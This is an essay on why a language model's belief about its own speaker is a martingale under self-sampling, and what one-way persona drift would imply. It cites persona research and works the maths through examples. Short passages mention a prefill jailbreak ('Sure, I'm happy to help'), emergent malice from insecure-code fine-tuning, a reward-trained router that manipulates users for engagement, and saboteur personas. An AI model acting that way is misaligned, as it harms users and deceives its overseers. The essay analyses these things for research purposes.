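# The martingale property of a language model's own samples, and what one-way persona drift implies

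## Speakers, predictions and the question of drift

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. (Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) To produce text, software draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most training text comes from somebody with habits, such as a lawyer, a teenager on a forum or a villain in a novel. A good guess about who is writing helps predict the next word, so many researchers describe a language model as inferring a speaker from the text and then continuing as that speaker. The speaker is the author or character that the model treats as the source of the text, and it is usually called a persona when it shows in behaviour.

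Chatbots sometimes change character over a long exchange. Probability theory supports only part of the explanation that a model infers the speaker from its own earlier words and so strengthens the inference. Suppose a model did this inference exactly and drew its words from its own predictions. Its "belief", meaning only the probabilities that its predictions imply for each speaker, would be a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The belief would concentrate on one speaker within each run, but its average over many runs would not change.

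### Inferring a speaker from words

Start with a list of possible speakers and a prior, which is the probability of each one before any text has appeared. Each speaker also has habits of speech, meaning a probability for every next word given what came before. Bayes' rule combines the two. It multiplies each speaker's prior by the probability that this speaker would have produced the text, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

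P(speaker | text) = P(speaker) × P(text | speaker) / P(text)

The left-hand side is the speaker posterior. To predict the next word, the model does not have to settle on one speaker. It can average the speakers' separate predictions, giving each the weight that the speaker posterior assigns:

P(next word | text) = sum over speakers of P(speaker | text) × P(next word | text, speaker)

This average is the posterior predictive.

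Suppose there are two speakers, A and B, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. At every position, A uses a certain marker word with probability 0.8 and B uses it with probability 0.3, whatever came before. The chance that the first word is the marker is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Speaker A accounts for 0.48 of that 0.60, so if the marker appears, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. The chance that the next word is also the marker then rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because A's rate now has more weight in the average. If the first word is anything else, the probability of A falls to 0.3.

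Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a language model. The best argument for expecting one to behave this way anyway comes from the training objective, which penalises a network more heavily the less probability it gave to the word that came next. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers, the standard language-model architecture, trained on sequences from a two-stage process in which a hidden source is drawn at random from a prior and then generates the sequence. On such data, the posterior predictive has the lowest expected penalty at every position. A network with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation would match it exactly, while a real network only comes close.

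That set-up uses the ordinary penalty for language models, but its data are different, as Baker and colleagues point out. Web text comes without a list of speakers or a stated prior, so for a commercial model the weighted average is a theory about the network that needs testing. *PICLe* (2024), a method for choosing the examples in a prompt, applies this theory. It treats the model's output as a weighted mixture of personas and looks for examples that raise the weight of the target persona.

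A model's predictions can be divided among speakers in more than one way, as a comment points out under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 essay on chatbots that turn into the opposite of what their makers intended. In the example above, A and B could be replaced by a single speaker C who uses the marker with probability 0.60 at first, 0.70 after one marker, and so on through every possible history. C gives exactly the same predictions as the mixture of A and B, so the words alone cannot show whether there are two steady speakers and uncertainty about which one is talking, or one changeable speaker and no uncertainty. Any claim that a model's belief about the speaker has moved therefore depends on which speakers were first chosen to measure.

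### The model's own words as evidence

In self-sampling, a model draws its next text from its own predictive distribution and adds it to the context. The Bayesian update over speakers is the same for this text as for text from outside. If the random draw in the example produces the marker, the probability of A rises to 0.8, just as it would if a person had typed the word. A second marker raises it to about 0.91. These two random draws have shifted the probabilities a long way, although nobody outside the model has supplied any information about the speaker.

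People expect personas to reinforce themselves because a sentence in character raises the weight the model gives that character, which makes another such sentence more likely. Attackers exploit a similar effect by making a chatbot's answer begin with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, I'm happy to help". The most consistent continuation is then to help, even with a request the chatbot would normally refuse.

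One small experiment shows something like the update in progress. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, with instructions to be a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. He then fed each answer back to the same model with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and measured each token's surprisal, or how improbable it was under the model's predictions. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times what it was when the instruction matched the role. By token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably. G. interprets this as belief moving from the Assistant to the role as evidence comes in, though he warns that he is speculating.

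This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't require it. A network with no representation of pirates would also predict the later words better if it simply picked up the vocabulary of the recent text. The curves also can't show how quickly the network adjusted, because they are running averages and the poor predictions of the opening words still affect later values.

### The persona selection model

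The fullest recent statement of the speaker view is *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They credit the underlying idea to earlier writers and aim to name it and collect the evidence. In their account, pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which learns to simulate a great many characters by predicting how documents continue. Post-training on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" then adjusts the network so that the Assistant's replies are more helpful, accurate and harmless. They claim that post-training refines this one character, but that the network still works by simulating characters. Anthropic's shorter public summary, *The persona selection model*, describes the Assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay" and says the basic picture stays true afterwards.

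The view is useful because it explains odd results. Training a model to write insecure code when asked for ordinary code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious character would slip vulnerabilities into someone's program, so the training examples count as evidence that the Assistant is malicious. The broad malice does not appear if the prompts in the same training data explicitly request insecure code. This fits the explanation, because doing what a user asks is no sign of bad character.

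In terms of the A/B example, post-training raises the prior on the Assistant when the text is formatted as a chat, and it also changes how the Assistant speaks. On a strict version of this idea, fine-tuning is Bayesian conditioning and each training example is a piece of evidence, though Marks and colleagues consider that somewhat too strong. Post-training changes the network's parameters, so its effects carry over to every later conversation. The speaker posterior changes within a single text and starts afresh with the next one, and drift during a conversation concerns only this change within a text.

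Base and post-trained models differ in how they process their own writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the next-word distribution, which is near zero when one word is almost certain and grows as the probability spreads out. They ran the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B on answers to the same 20 prompts, written by the post-trained version and four other chat models. The post-trained version had markedly lower entropy on its own answers than on the others, while the base version showed almost no difference. When they repeated the comparison across all five chat models, each had the lowest entropy on its own text.

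In another model, OLMo-3 32B, the gap is absent from the base model. It appears after fine-tuning on example answers, but only inside the Assistant's turn, and later training on preferences between answers extends it to text outside that turn. Post-trained models also settle on a topic earlier. When G. and Lindsey asked for 50 answers to open prompts such as "Think of a food", the post-trained model repeatedly gave the same few answers, while the base model's answers varied widely.

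They interpret all this as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one. Speaker inference can explain some of it. If a post-trained model's list of speakers includes its own Assistant, whose next word is usually close to certain, then the model's own text is excellent evidence that the speaker is the most predictable one on the list, and this lowers entropy. The experiments used simple prompts and models that were well behind the frontier by 2026, so they are weak evidence about long working sessions with current systems.

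### Is the network more than its characters?

Marks and colleagues do not claim that characters explain everything, and they lay out a range of positions. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. At the other end, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. An intermediate position is that the network has a router, a learned mechanism that picks which character to run. For example, if a developer trains a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters wants to do so.

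The router could cause drift by moving a conversation from one speaker to another because the move had earned reward in training, even without evidence in the text that the speaker had changed. An observer who tracked only the personas would see steady movement and could easily mistake it for inference about who is speaking.

Some evidence suggests that a post-trained model is not a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, then let the model complete the user's sentence announcing the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, including some that swapped which side led to which task, the post-trained model still favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model usually stayed near even odds.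 The Assistant's preferences should not affect the result, because the user is the one reporting it. Defenders of the operating-system picture can answer that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters. That answer is consistent with the claim that all the aims belong to characters, but it concedes that the Assistant's traits can bias the network's predictions of other speakers.

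*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay critical of relying on personas to make superhuman AI safe, goes further, arguing that persona theory does not fully explain how AI behaves now or how it will behave later. The coin flips give at least modest support to the claim about current behavior. They do not show a hidden agent with plans of its own, and post-trained models still write much as base models do in most text outside chats.

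### Hardening and direction

Arguments about self-reinforcing personas often combine two claims that need separate evidence. The first, concentration, is that belief settles on one speaker as the text goes on, whichever speaker that is. The second, directional drift, is that belief moves on average towards a particular speaker. Detecting directional drift takes many runs from the same start.

The A/B example shows the difference between hardening and a shift in the average. Suppose the model writes a hundred long texts, each starting with a 0.6 probability of A. If 60 end with A nearly certain and 40 with B nearly certain, every run has hardened, but the average probability of A is still about 0.6. If 10 end with A nearly certain and 90 with B nearly certain, every run has hardened just as much, but the average has fallen to about 0.1. A single transcript is not enough to tell which case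 it came from.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* conflates the two claims. Its "luigi" is a well-behaved character, and its "waluigi" is a badly behaved one who may pretend to be good. The essay argues that a single rude reply rules out the luigi but a polite reply never rules out the waluigi, so every conversation must eventually collapse into the waluigi. Its evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which turned hostile in several published conversations and, according to the essay, never turned friendly again.

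Commenters on the post quickly found the gap in its argument. Suppose the luigi always outputs "A", the waluigi outputs "A" or "B" with equal chance, and each has a prior of one half. Every "A" doubles the odds on the luigi, so a "B" becomes less and less likely, and the chance of ever seeing one levels off at 50%. The sudden collapses all go towards the waluigi, but the luigi's slow gains in probability balance them. A later reply concedes that the original argument was "sloppy". Commenters did allow that an imperfect predictor could still drift, such as a model that loses old text from its memory. The Bing transcripts cannot settle the question, because people publish the conversations that go wrong.

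We should expect concentration from speaker inference, so finding it tells us little about whether anything is wrong. Directional drift is harder to explain. Researchers have since measured chat models moving away from the Assistant in certain kinds of conversation, but in those conversations a user also supplies words. Suppose a model writes alone, many times from the same opening, and its belief, averaged over those runs, still shifts towards the same character. Is it producing words with the wrong probabilities, or is it doing something with those words that is not Bayesian inference?

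## Why a model's own samples leave its expected belief unchanged

That question only makes sense because an exact Bayesian that wrote alone would show no shift on average. The proof takes a few lines. Start with some text and consider one possible next word. Once the word is in the text, Bayes' rule gives each speaker a new probability:

P(speaker | text, word) = P(speaker | text) × P(word | text, speaker) / P(word | text)

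Before the draw, nobody knows which word will come. The expected new probability is therefore an average over all possible words, with each word's chance as its weight. In self-sampling, the chance of a word is P(word | text), the posterior predictive, which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel, and the average becomes:

sum over words of P(speaker | text) × P(word | text, speaker) = P(speaker | text)

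The two sides are equal because any one speaker's probabilities for the next word add up to one.

In the A/B example, the marker word raises the probability of A to 0.8, and any other word lowers it to 0.3. The average is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.60, which equals the starting probability.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuitive reason for this old result. Thinking about data you might see later gives you no new information, so the average of the beliefs you might end up with has to equal your current belief. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst compares two hypotheses about a series of trials. Under the first, the chance of success is exactly one half. Under the second, it is unknown and every value is equally likely. The analyst starts with equal confidence in each and then sees five successes in a row, which raises the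 probability of the second hypothesis to 0.84. A sixth success now has a chance of 0.80 and would raise that probability to 0.90, while a failure has a chance of 0.20 and would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 0.84.

A sentence in character makes another such sentence more likely, but a sentence that doesn't fit makes the model less confident in the character. The argument that personas reinforce themselves leaves out this loss, which grows relative to the gain from a fitting sentence as the model becomes more confident. When the probability of A is 0.6, a marker raises it by 0.20 and any other word lowers it by 0.30. At 0.8, a marker raises it by only about 0.11, while any other word lowers it by about 0.27.

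### Why the source of the words matters

The proof requires only that the model draws each word with the same probabilities it uses to update on that word. The list of speakers doesn't have to be realistic, the prior doesn't have to be sensible, and each word may depend on the words before it, as in real sentences.

In the A/B example, if the marker appears with probability r, the expected new probability of A is 0.3 + 0.5r, which equals 0.6 only when r is 0.60. If speaker A is typing, r is 0.8 and the expected probability of A rises to 0.70. If B is typing, r is 0.3 and it falls to 0.45. In both cases the average belief moves towards the truth, as it should when the text provides evidence about who is typing.

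This is why self-sampling is a sharp test. When the model writes the text, the software already has r, because it used r to make the draw, so the average should not move, whatever the world is like. If a person writes the text instead, movement in the average could come from a fault in the model or from real information about the person, and separating the two requires knowing how that person writes. A model can pass the test without being Bayesian, since a belief that never responded to any word would also pass.

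### From one word to a whole text

The one-step result extends to any number of words. The table lists the four possible patterns for the first two words in the A/B example.

| First two words | Chance | Probability of A afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| marker, marker | 0.42 | 0.914 | 0.384 |
| marker, other | 0.18 | 0.533 | 0.096 |
| other, marker | 0.18 | 0.533 | 0.096 |
| other, other | 0.22 | 0.109 | 0.024 |

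The products must add up to 0.600 because the expected belief after the second word equals the belief after the first, whatever the first word was, and the beliefs after the first word average 0.60. The same argument extends the result to three words, then four, and so on. Metodiev and colleagues note that it holds whether one looks ahead by one observation or by 100 billion. It also holds from any starting point, so if a user's prompt has already moved the probability of A to 0.9, the average over many continuations stays at 0.9.

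In an individual run, the belief moves away from its starting value. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined to the range from 0 to 1 must eventually settle down. We can see where it settles by tracking the odds, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The odds start at 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Every marker multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67, and every other word multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Twenty words with 16 markers, A's usual rate, bring the odds to about 65,000 to 1, while twenty words at B's usual rate bring them close to 0.

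We can talk about A's usual rate even though neither A nor B is writing. Drawing each word from the weighted average and updating the weights produces exactly the same distribution of texts as picking a speaker at the start, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and letting that speaker write everything. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about a single choice, and multiplying the probabilities of successive words extends it to a whole text. So 60% of runs read like A throughout, and the probability of A approaches 1 in those runs and 0 in the other 40%.

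The martingale property gives the same 60% without the imaginary speaker. If every run ends at 0 or 1 and the average is still 0.6, the chance of ending at 1 must be 0.6. The count in a real experiment will vary, so in a hundred runs A would typically win about 55 to 65.

The same reasoning limits how often an unlikely character can take over. Suppose the probability of a villain starts at 0.05, and we stop each run as soon as that probability reaches 0.95. The average probability over all runs is still 0.05. Each stopped run has a probability of at least 0.95, so stopped runs can make up at most 0.05 / 0.95 of all runs, or about one in 19.

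Belief can become certain about the speaker by the end of a run only if the speakers' habits differ. If A and B had the same habits, the probability of A would stay at 0.6. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states the formal condition, called identifiability, in a version of Doob's consistency theorem. Identifiability requires that no two values of the hidden variable, here the speaker, give the same distribution over observations. If this condition holds and the observations are independent once the speaker is known, belief converges on the actual speaker with probability one.

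In real text, the evidence may run out before the model becomes certain which novelist is writing. For example, two novelists may differ in their opening pages and write almost identically afterwards. The model's belief still settles, and its average across runs still equals its starting value, but in some runs it settles between 0 and 1.

*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) explains that the theorem guarantees convergence on the truth only for a set of possibilities with a prior probability of 1. A speaker to whom the model gives no prior probability can therefore fall outside the guarantee. This is a problem when people write the text, because a person may be unlike any speaker in the model's prior, but it doesn't arise in self-sampling, because a model never writes as a speaker to whom it gives no probability.

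### Pólya's urn

The standard example of this kind of feedback is the Pólya urn. Pólya introduced it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. Each red draw makes the next draw more likely to be red, just as each sentence in character makes another one more likely.

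Suppose the urn starts with three red balls and one blue, so that the red share is 0.75. With probability 0.75 the next draw is red and the share rises to 4/5. With probability 0.25 it is blue and the share falls to 3/5. The average is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. For an urn with r red balls out of n, the expected share after the next draw is:

(r / n) × (r + 1) / (n + 1) + ((n − r) / n) × r / (n + 1) = r / n

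So the red share is a martingale, even though every draw reinforces the colour that came up.

The urn is also an exact Bayesian predictor. If a coin lands red with unknown probability p, a common way to describe uncertainty about p is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). After k reds in n tosses, Bayes' rule updates it to Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The mean of this new distribution, (a + k) / (a + b + n), is the Bayesian's probability of red on the next toss. An urn that began with a red and b blue balls would, after the same results, hold a + k red balls out of a + b + n, so its red share equals the Bayesian's prediction at every step. *Characterization of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (2023) also notes the converse, that anyone who starts with a Beta prior over the coin's bias will make the urn's predictions.

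With one ball of each colour, the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After n draws, any particular sequence with k reds has probability k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!, and there are n! / (k! × (n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1 / (n + 1), whatever k is. After 100 draws, for example, each number of reds from 0 to 100 has probability 1/101. Pemantle writes that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept that the urn has a random limit. Researchers in other fields have rediscovered the effect and given it names such as "lock-in", a term used mainly by economists.

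If an urn starts with three red balls and one blue, the final share of red follows Beta(3, 1), which has density 3x² at a share of x. Red ends below half with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5%, and above half in the other 87.5% of urns. The average share of red is still 75%, because red averages about 80.4% in the urns where it ends with a majority and 37.5% in the rest, and 0.875 × 0.804 + 0.125 × 0.375 ≈ 0.75. Counting only which colour ends with a majority could wrongly suggest that the process favours red. The average stays the same because every ball is equally likely to be drawn, and a distorted drawing rule can change it.

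The urn usually settles at a mixed share such as 0.62, whereas belief in speaker A goes to 0 or 1. This is because the urn corresponds to an infinite set of speakers, one for every possible rate of red, and its share is the predicted probability that the next draw is red. As the draws accumulate, the Bayesian becomes sure of the rate, which can be anything between 0 and 1. The matching quantity in the A/B example is the probability of the marker word, which starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.8 in 60% of runs and at 0.3 in the rest, because those are the only two possible rates. A finite set of speakers is a natural model for a choice between a helpful assistant and a saboteur. The urn suits a trait that comes in degrees, such as sarcasm, where a run can settle at an intermediate level.

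In an urn of 1,000 balls, one more draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the early draws have by far the most influence. According to *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023), adding d balls per draw instead of one changes the limiting distribution of the share from Beta(a, b) to Beta(a / d, b / d). If the urn with three red balls and one blue gained 100 balls per draw, nearly every run would end almost entirely in one colour, and that colour would be red about three quarters of the time. The urn would then behave much like a contest between two speakers, with the average share of red still at 0.75.

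### When order carries no information

In the A/B table, "marker, other" and "other, marker" have the same probability. Likewise, if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the sequences red-red-blue, red-blue-red and blue-red-red each have probability 1/12. Sequences whose probability does not depend on the order of their items are called exchangeable.

Bruno de Finetti's theorem, as presented in Fortini and Petrone's *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), says that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as a two-stage process that first picks a distribution at random and then draws every item independently from it. The rule for picking the distribution acts as a prior. So a predictor that treats order as irrelevant behaves as if it had a prior over hidden distributions, even if nobody gave it one.

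Fortini and Petrone stress that this describes how a predictor uses information and need not describe how the data arose. When someone draws balls from an urn with a fixed but unknown mix of colours, nobody picked the mix from a prior. Likewise, a language model can write as if someone had chosen a speaker at the start, without the network ever making that choice.

Words in a sentence are not exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different probabilities. A weaker condition allows order to matter. A sequence is conditionally identically distributed if, given everything so far, every later item has the same distribution as the next one. In the A/B example, if the first word is a marker, the second has a 0.70 chance of being one. Before the second is seen, the third and the thousandth also have a 0.70 chance. Fortini and Petrone cite a proof that this condition holds exactly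 when the predictions form a martingale. Such a sequence need not be exchangeable at first, but it becomes approximately exchangeable in the long run.

Ordinary prose doesn't meet even this weaker condition. After "once upon a", "time" is almost certain to be the next word but very unlikely to be the one after it. The condition suits repeated observations of the same kind, such as coin flips or answers to one question, and experimenters have used such data to test the property on language models.

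The argument works for any fixed claim, meaning one that stays the same at every point in the text. "The speaker is A" is a fixed claim, and so is a claim about the text itself, such as "a threat appears in the first thousand words". Multiplying a model's next-word probabilities gives a probability for every complete text, and therefore for every fixed claim about the text. Under self-sampling, these probabilities are martingales even if the network has no representation of speakers. If a measured belief about a fixed claim drifts on average, either the software did not sample from the model's predictions or the measurement differs from the probability those predictions imply.

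### Letting a predictor write its own data

Statisticians use this behaviour to measure uncertainty. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, because if you had data on the whole population, you could calculate the quantity you want. Their method, predictive resampling, fills in the missing data from the predictor's own forecasts. Starting with the real observations, it draws the next one from the predictive distribution, updates the predictor as though that draw were real, and continues until the data set is very large. It then calculates the quantity of interest. Repeating this from the original observations gives a spread of answers, which measures the uncertainty that the real data left.

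In one of their examples, they estimate the mean of a normal distribution with a known variance of 1. They generated ten observations with a true mean of 2, from which a standard Bayesian analysis estimated the mean as 1.84. They then repeatedly extended these data with 1,000 simulated observations, updating the estimate after each one. The estimate settled on a different value in each run, and the distribution of those values closely matched the posterior from the ordinary formula. By Doob's theorem, the match becomes exact as the number of simulated observations goes to infinity. The values centred on 1.84, the estimate from the original ten observations, because adding simulated data could not move their average closer to 2.

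Fong and colleagues also allow predictors that have no explicit prior. They require that the predictions converge in each run and that the expected final prediction equal the current one. They write that the procedure "should merely return uncertainty". Conditionally identically distributed sequences meet both requirements, and the resulting distribution of answers is called a martingale posterior. In the simplest case, each observed value is a ball of its own colour in a Pólya urn. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (Rooijakkers and Fong, 2026) applies the method to the rate at which events occur across a region, simulating the events that have not yet happened.

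Running a language model many times from one prompt is the same kind of procedure. If the model were an exact Bayesian, the proportion of runs that ended with each speaker would approximate the posterior over speakers at the end of the prompt.

### Certainty without knowledge

By the end of a run, the model may give A a probability of 0.999 even though it has received no outside information. Whether that confidence is a mistake depends on what "speaker" refers to. Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind use a game to analyse the problem. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's play, which don't include what the expert knew.

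When the model watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is in box 1. Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random. If it then treats its own pick as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it chose, though the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It doesn't violate the martingale property, because belief in box 1 goes from one half to either 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average is still one half.

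Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as a causal intervention. An intervention sets a variable directly, which cuts the variable's link to its usual causes. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, so the model should learn nothing from the choice itself, only from what happens next.

They also simulated a model imitating a noisy expert on five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In two of the three runs in which the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine. In one of these it played almost nothing else for twenty rounds and won only five times. It kept playing the wrong machine because choosing a machine multiplies the odds on that machine, against any other, by 0.6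 / 0.1 = 6, while a loss multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. Each losing round therefore doubled the odds on the machine that had just lost. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs moved towards the best machine. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the odds show that the lock-in was not just chance.

A model's own words give it no evidence about anything that was settled before it wrote them. Suppose a model is given the first half of a letter by a real person, assigns a probability of 0.6 to the writer being a lawyer, and then finishes the letter. That probability may soon rise to nearly 1, but the text the model added is not evidence about the person who wrote the first half. The martingale property ensures that about 40% of the continuations indicate that the writer is not a lawyer, but it doesn't reduce the model's overconfidence within any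 single continuation.

Fiction is different because there is no earlier fact to get wrong. When a model invents a character, the words it writes help decide who that character is, so concentration is how the character takes shape. Ortega and colleagues allow for this, pointing out that if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, becoming certain after choosing would be correct.

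If the model treated every word it wrote as an intervention, the probability of A in the A/B example would stay at 0.6 after every word, and the chance of a marker would stay at 0.60. A long text would then have markers in about 60% of positions, which matches neither A's 80% nor B's 30%. To write like any one of its speakers, the model has to take its earlier words into account.

Ortega and colleagues note that both treatments give nearly the same predictions if the prompt already identifies the hidden facts, but that the gap can be very large when the prompt is ambiguous. Training can correct the delusion. They propose letting the model act and then penalising it for giving low probability to the action the expert would have taken. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that developers can first train on records that omit the expert's hidden information, which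 is an efficient way to learn the structure of a task, and then remove the delusion with little fine-tuning on the correct distribution. A model with this further training may no longer treat its own words as evidence as a pure predictor does.

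## One-way changes that an exact Bayesian can also show

The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed claim, averaged over all runs, when the model writes all of the text itself. A slightly different measurement can easily show a steady change in one direction, even in a model whose predictions and updates are perfect.

### Labels and curved scores

Suppose every run starts with a probability of 0.9 that the speaker is the Assistant and 0.1 that it is a saboteur. At each point, a judge who knows the model's probabilities names the more likely speaker. At first the judge says "Assistant" in every run. Once each run has settled on one speaker, the judge says "Assistant" in 90% of runs and "saboteur" in 10%. A chart of these labels would show the Assistant's share falling, although its mean probability across runs was 0.9 throughout. The share falls because the early labels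 left out the 10% probability of a saboteur.

This effect can change the label in at most 20% of runs at any one time. The judge can drop the Assistant label only in runs where the Assistant's probability has fallen to one half or less, which leaves the alternatives with a combined probability of at least one half. That combined probability still averages 0.1 over all runs, so at most 0.1 / 0.5 of runs can be in that state. If the judge has changed the label in 40% of runs, labelling alone can't explain it.

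Smoother scores can drift too. By Jensen's inequality, if a function's graph curves upwards like a bowl, its average value is at least as large as its value at the average input. Self-sampling spreads out the beliefs in individual runs without changing their average, so a bowl-shaped score tends to rise and a dome-shaped one tends to fall.

Confidence, meaning the probability of the likelier speaker, rises on average. In the A/B example it starts at 0.6. A marker word, which has probability 0.6, raises it to 0.8, and any other word leaves B with 0.7, so the average after one word is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76. Log probability, by contrast, falls on average for whichever speaker is tracked, because the logarithm is concave. It goes from −0.51 to −0.62 for A and from −0.92 to −1.11 for B.

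Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, are convenient because the evidence from successive words adds up. As a function of probability, they curve upwards above one half and downwards below it, so Jensen's inequality doesn't settle which way their average moves, and we have to calculate it. The log-odds of A start at 0.41 and move to 1.39 after a marker or −0.85 after any other word, for an average of 0.49. The average keeps rising by about 0.087 per word. After 100 words it is about 9.1, which converts to a probability of 0.9999 for A, although the average probability is still 0.60. If A and B had started level, the average log-odds would have drifted towards B instead, because a typical text by B is slightly stronger evidence for B than a typical text by A is for A.

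### Transcripts chosen by their endings

Self-sampling is equivalent to picking one speaker at the start, so we can sort the runs by speaker. In A's runs, the expected probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after one word and 0.76 after two. In B's runs, it falls to 0.45 and then 0.36. Weighted by their shares of 60% and 40%, the two groups average 0.60 at every step.

By the end of a long text, it is usually obvious which speaker produced it, so choosing transcripts by their endings amounts to choosing them by speaker. Such a collection always shows drift towards the chosen ending. If a villain starts with a probability of 0.05, about 1,000 runs in 20,000 will end with the villain in charge, and in each of those the villain's probability climbs from 0.05 to nearly 1. Published alone, those 1,000 runs would look alarming, but they would not be evidence of directional drift without a count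 of the runs that began the same way and ended well.

People can also select runs by accident. Suppose users close the chat whenever the first word isn't a marker. The second-word records then come only from the chats that stayed open, where the probability of A after the first word averaged 0.8. Stopping runs early doesn't bias the average if the researcher keeps the closed chats in it at their last value of 0.3, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The bias comes from leaving those chats out.

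### Characters who change

So far each speaker has stayed the same throughout, but characters in stories sometimes change. Suppose that in the training text a good character turns bad with probability 0.02 at each turn of a dialogue, and a bad one never turns good. If a model has learned this pattern exactly and starts out certain that the character is good, the probability it assigns to the character still being good after 50 turns will average 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. This average is the same whether the text makes the change obvious or barely noticeable.

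This doesn't contradict the proof, because "the character is good now" is a different claim at every turn. Reading a new line leaves the average belief unchanged, but accounting for the 2% chance that the character has just become bad then multiplies it by 0.98.

"The character will be good at turn 50" is a fixed claim, so its probability is a martingale. It starts at 0.36 and averages 0.36 at every later point. For example, after ten turns the average belief that the character is still good is 0.82 and the chance of lasting another forty turns is 0.45, which multiply to 0.36. Equivalently, the belief at turn t that the character is still good, divided by 0.98 to the power t, is a martingale, so a researcher who knew the 2% rate could correct for the expected decline.

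The average probability that a character is good falls toward zero only because bad characters never become good again. If they did so with probability 0.03 a turn, the average would approach 0.03 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.6. After 50 turns, it would be about 0.63 for a character who started good and about 0.55 for one who started bad. If good characters in fiction turn bad much more often than bad characters turn good, the Waluigi essay could be partly right about the direction of drift, even for a model that makes no errors of inference.

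The 2% rate might also be wrong for the situation. A model could learn it from novels and apply it to an Assistant that is supposed to stay the same. It would then write too many Assistants who go bad, which is a problem for whoever deployed it. But its updates would still match its own predictions, so it would pass a test of the martingale property on fixed claims.

### Words from outside the model

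An exact Bayesian's belief can move in the same direction in every run if a person types part of the text and does the same thing each time.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the Assistant and 0.1 to a flattering companion. In its training text, 60% of messages to the companion are distressed, compared with 10% of messages to the Assistant. The model's probability of a distressed message is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. If one arrives, the probability of the Assistant falls to 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6. If some other message arrives, it rises to about 0.95. The average of these two values, weighted by the model's probability for each kind of message, is the original 0.9.

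Now suppose an experimenter opens every conversation with a distressed message. The probability of the Assistant falls to 0.6 in every run. If a second distressed message counts as fresh evidence of the same strength, it falls to 0.2. Every update follows Bayes' rule, but the average moves because distressed messages arrive 100% of the time and the model gave them a probability of 15%. To remove this source of movement, the experimenter would have to sample the user's messages from the model's own predictions.

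The same applies to search results, files and replies from a different model. However, the experimenter's script is not evidence about which character is on the other end, so a model that treats it as ordinary conversation may calculate correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

### Dorst's case for predictable drift

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, makes the more radical proposal that a rational person's belief in a fixed claim can drift on average. Dorst argues that we can often predict how our own opinions will shift, and that this can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it.

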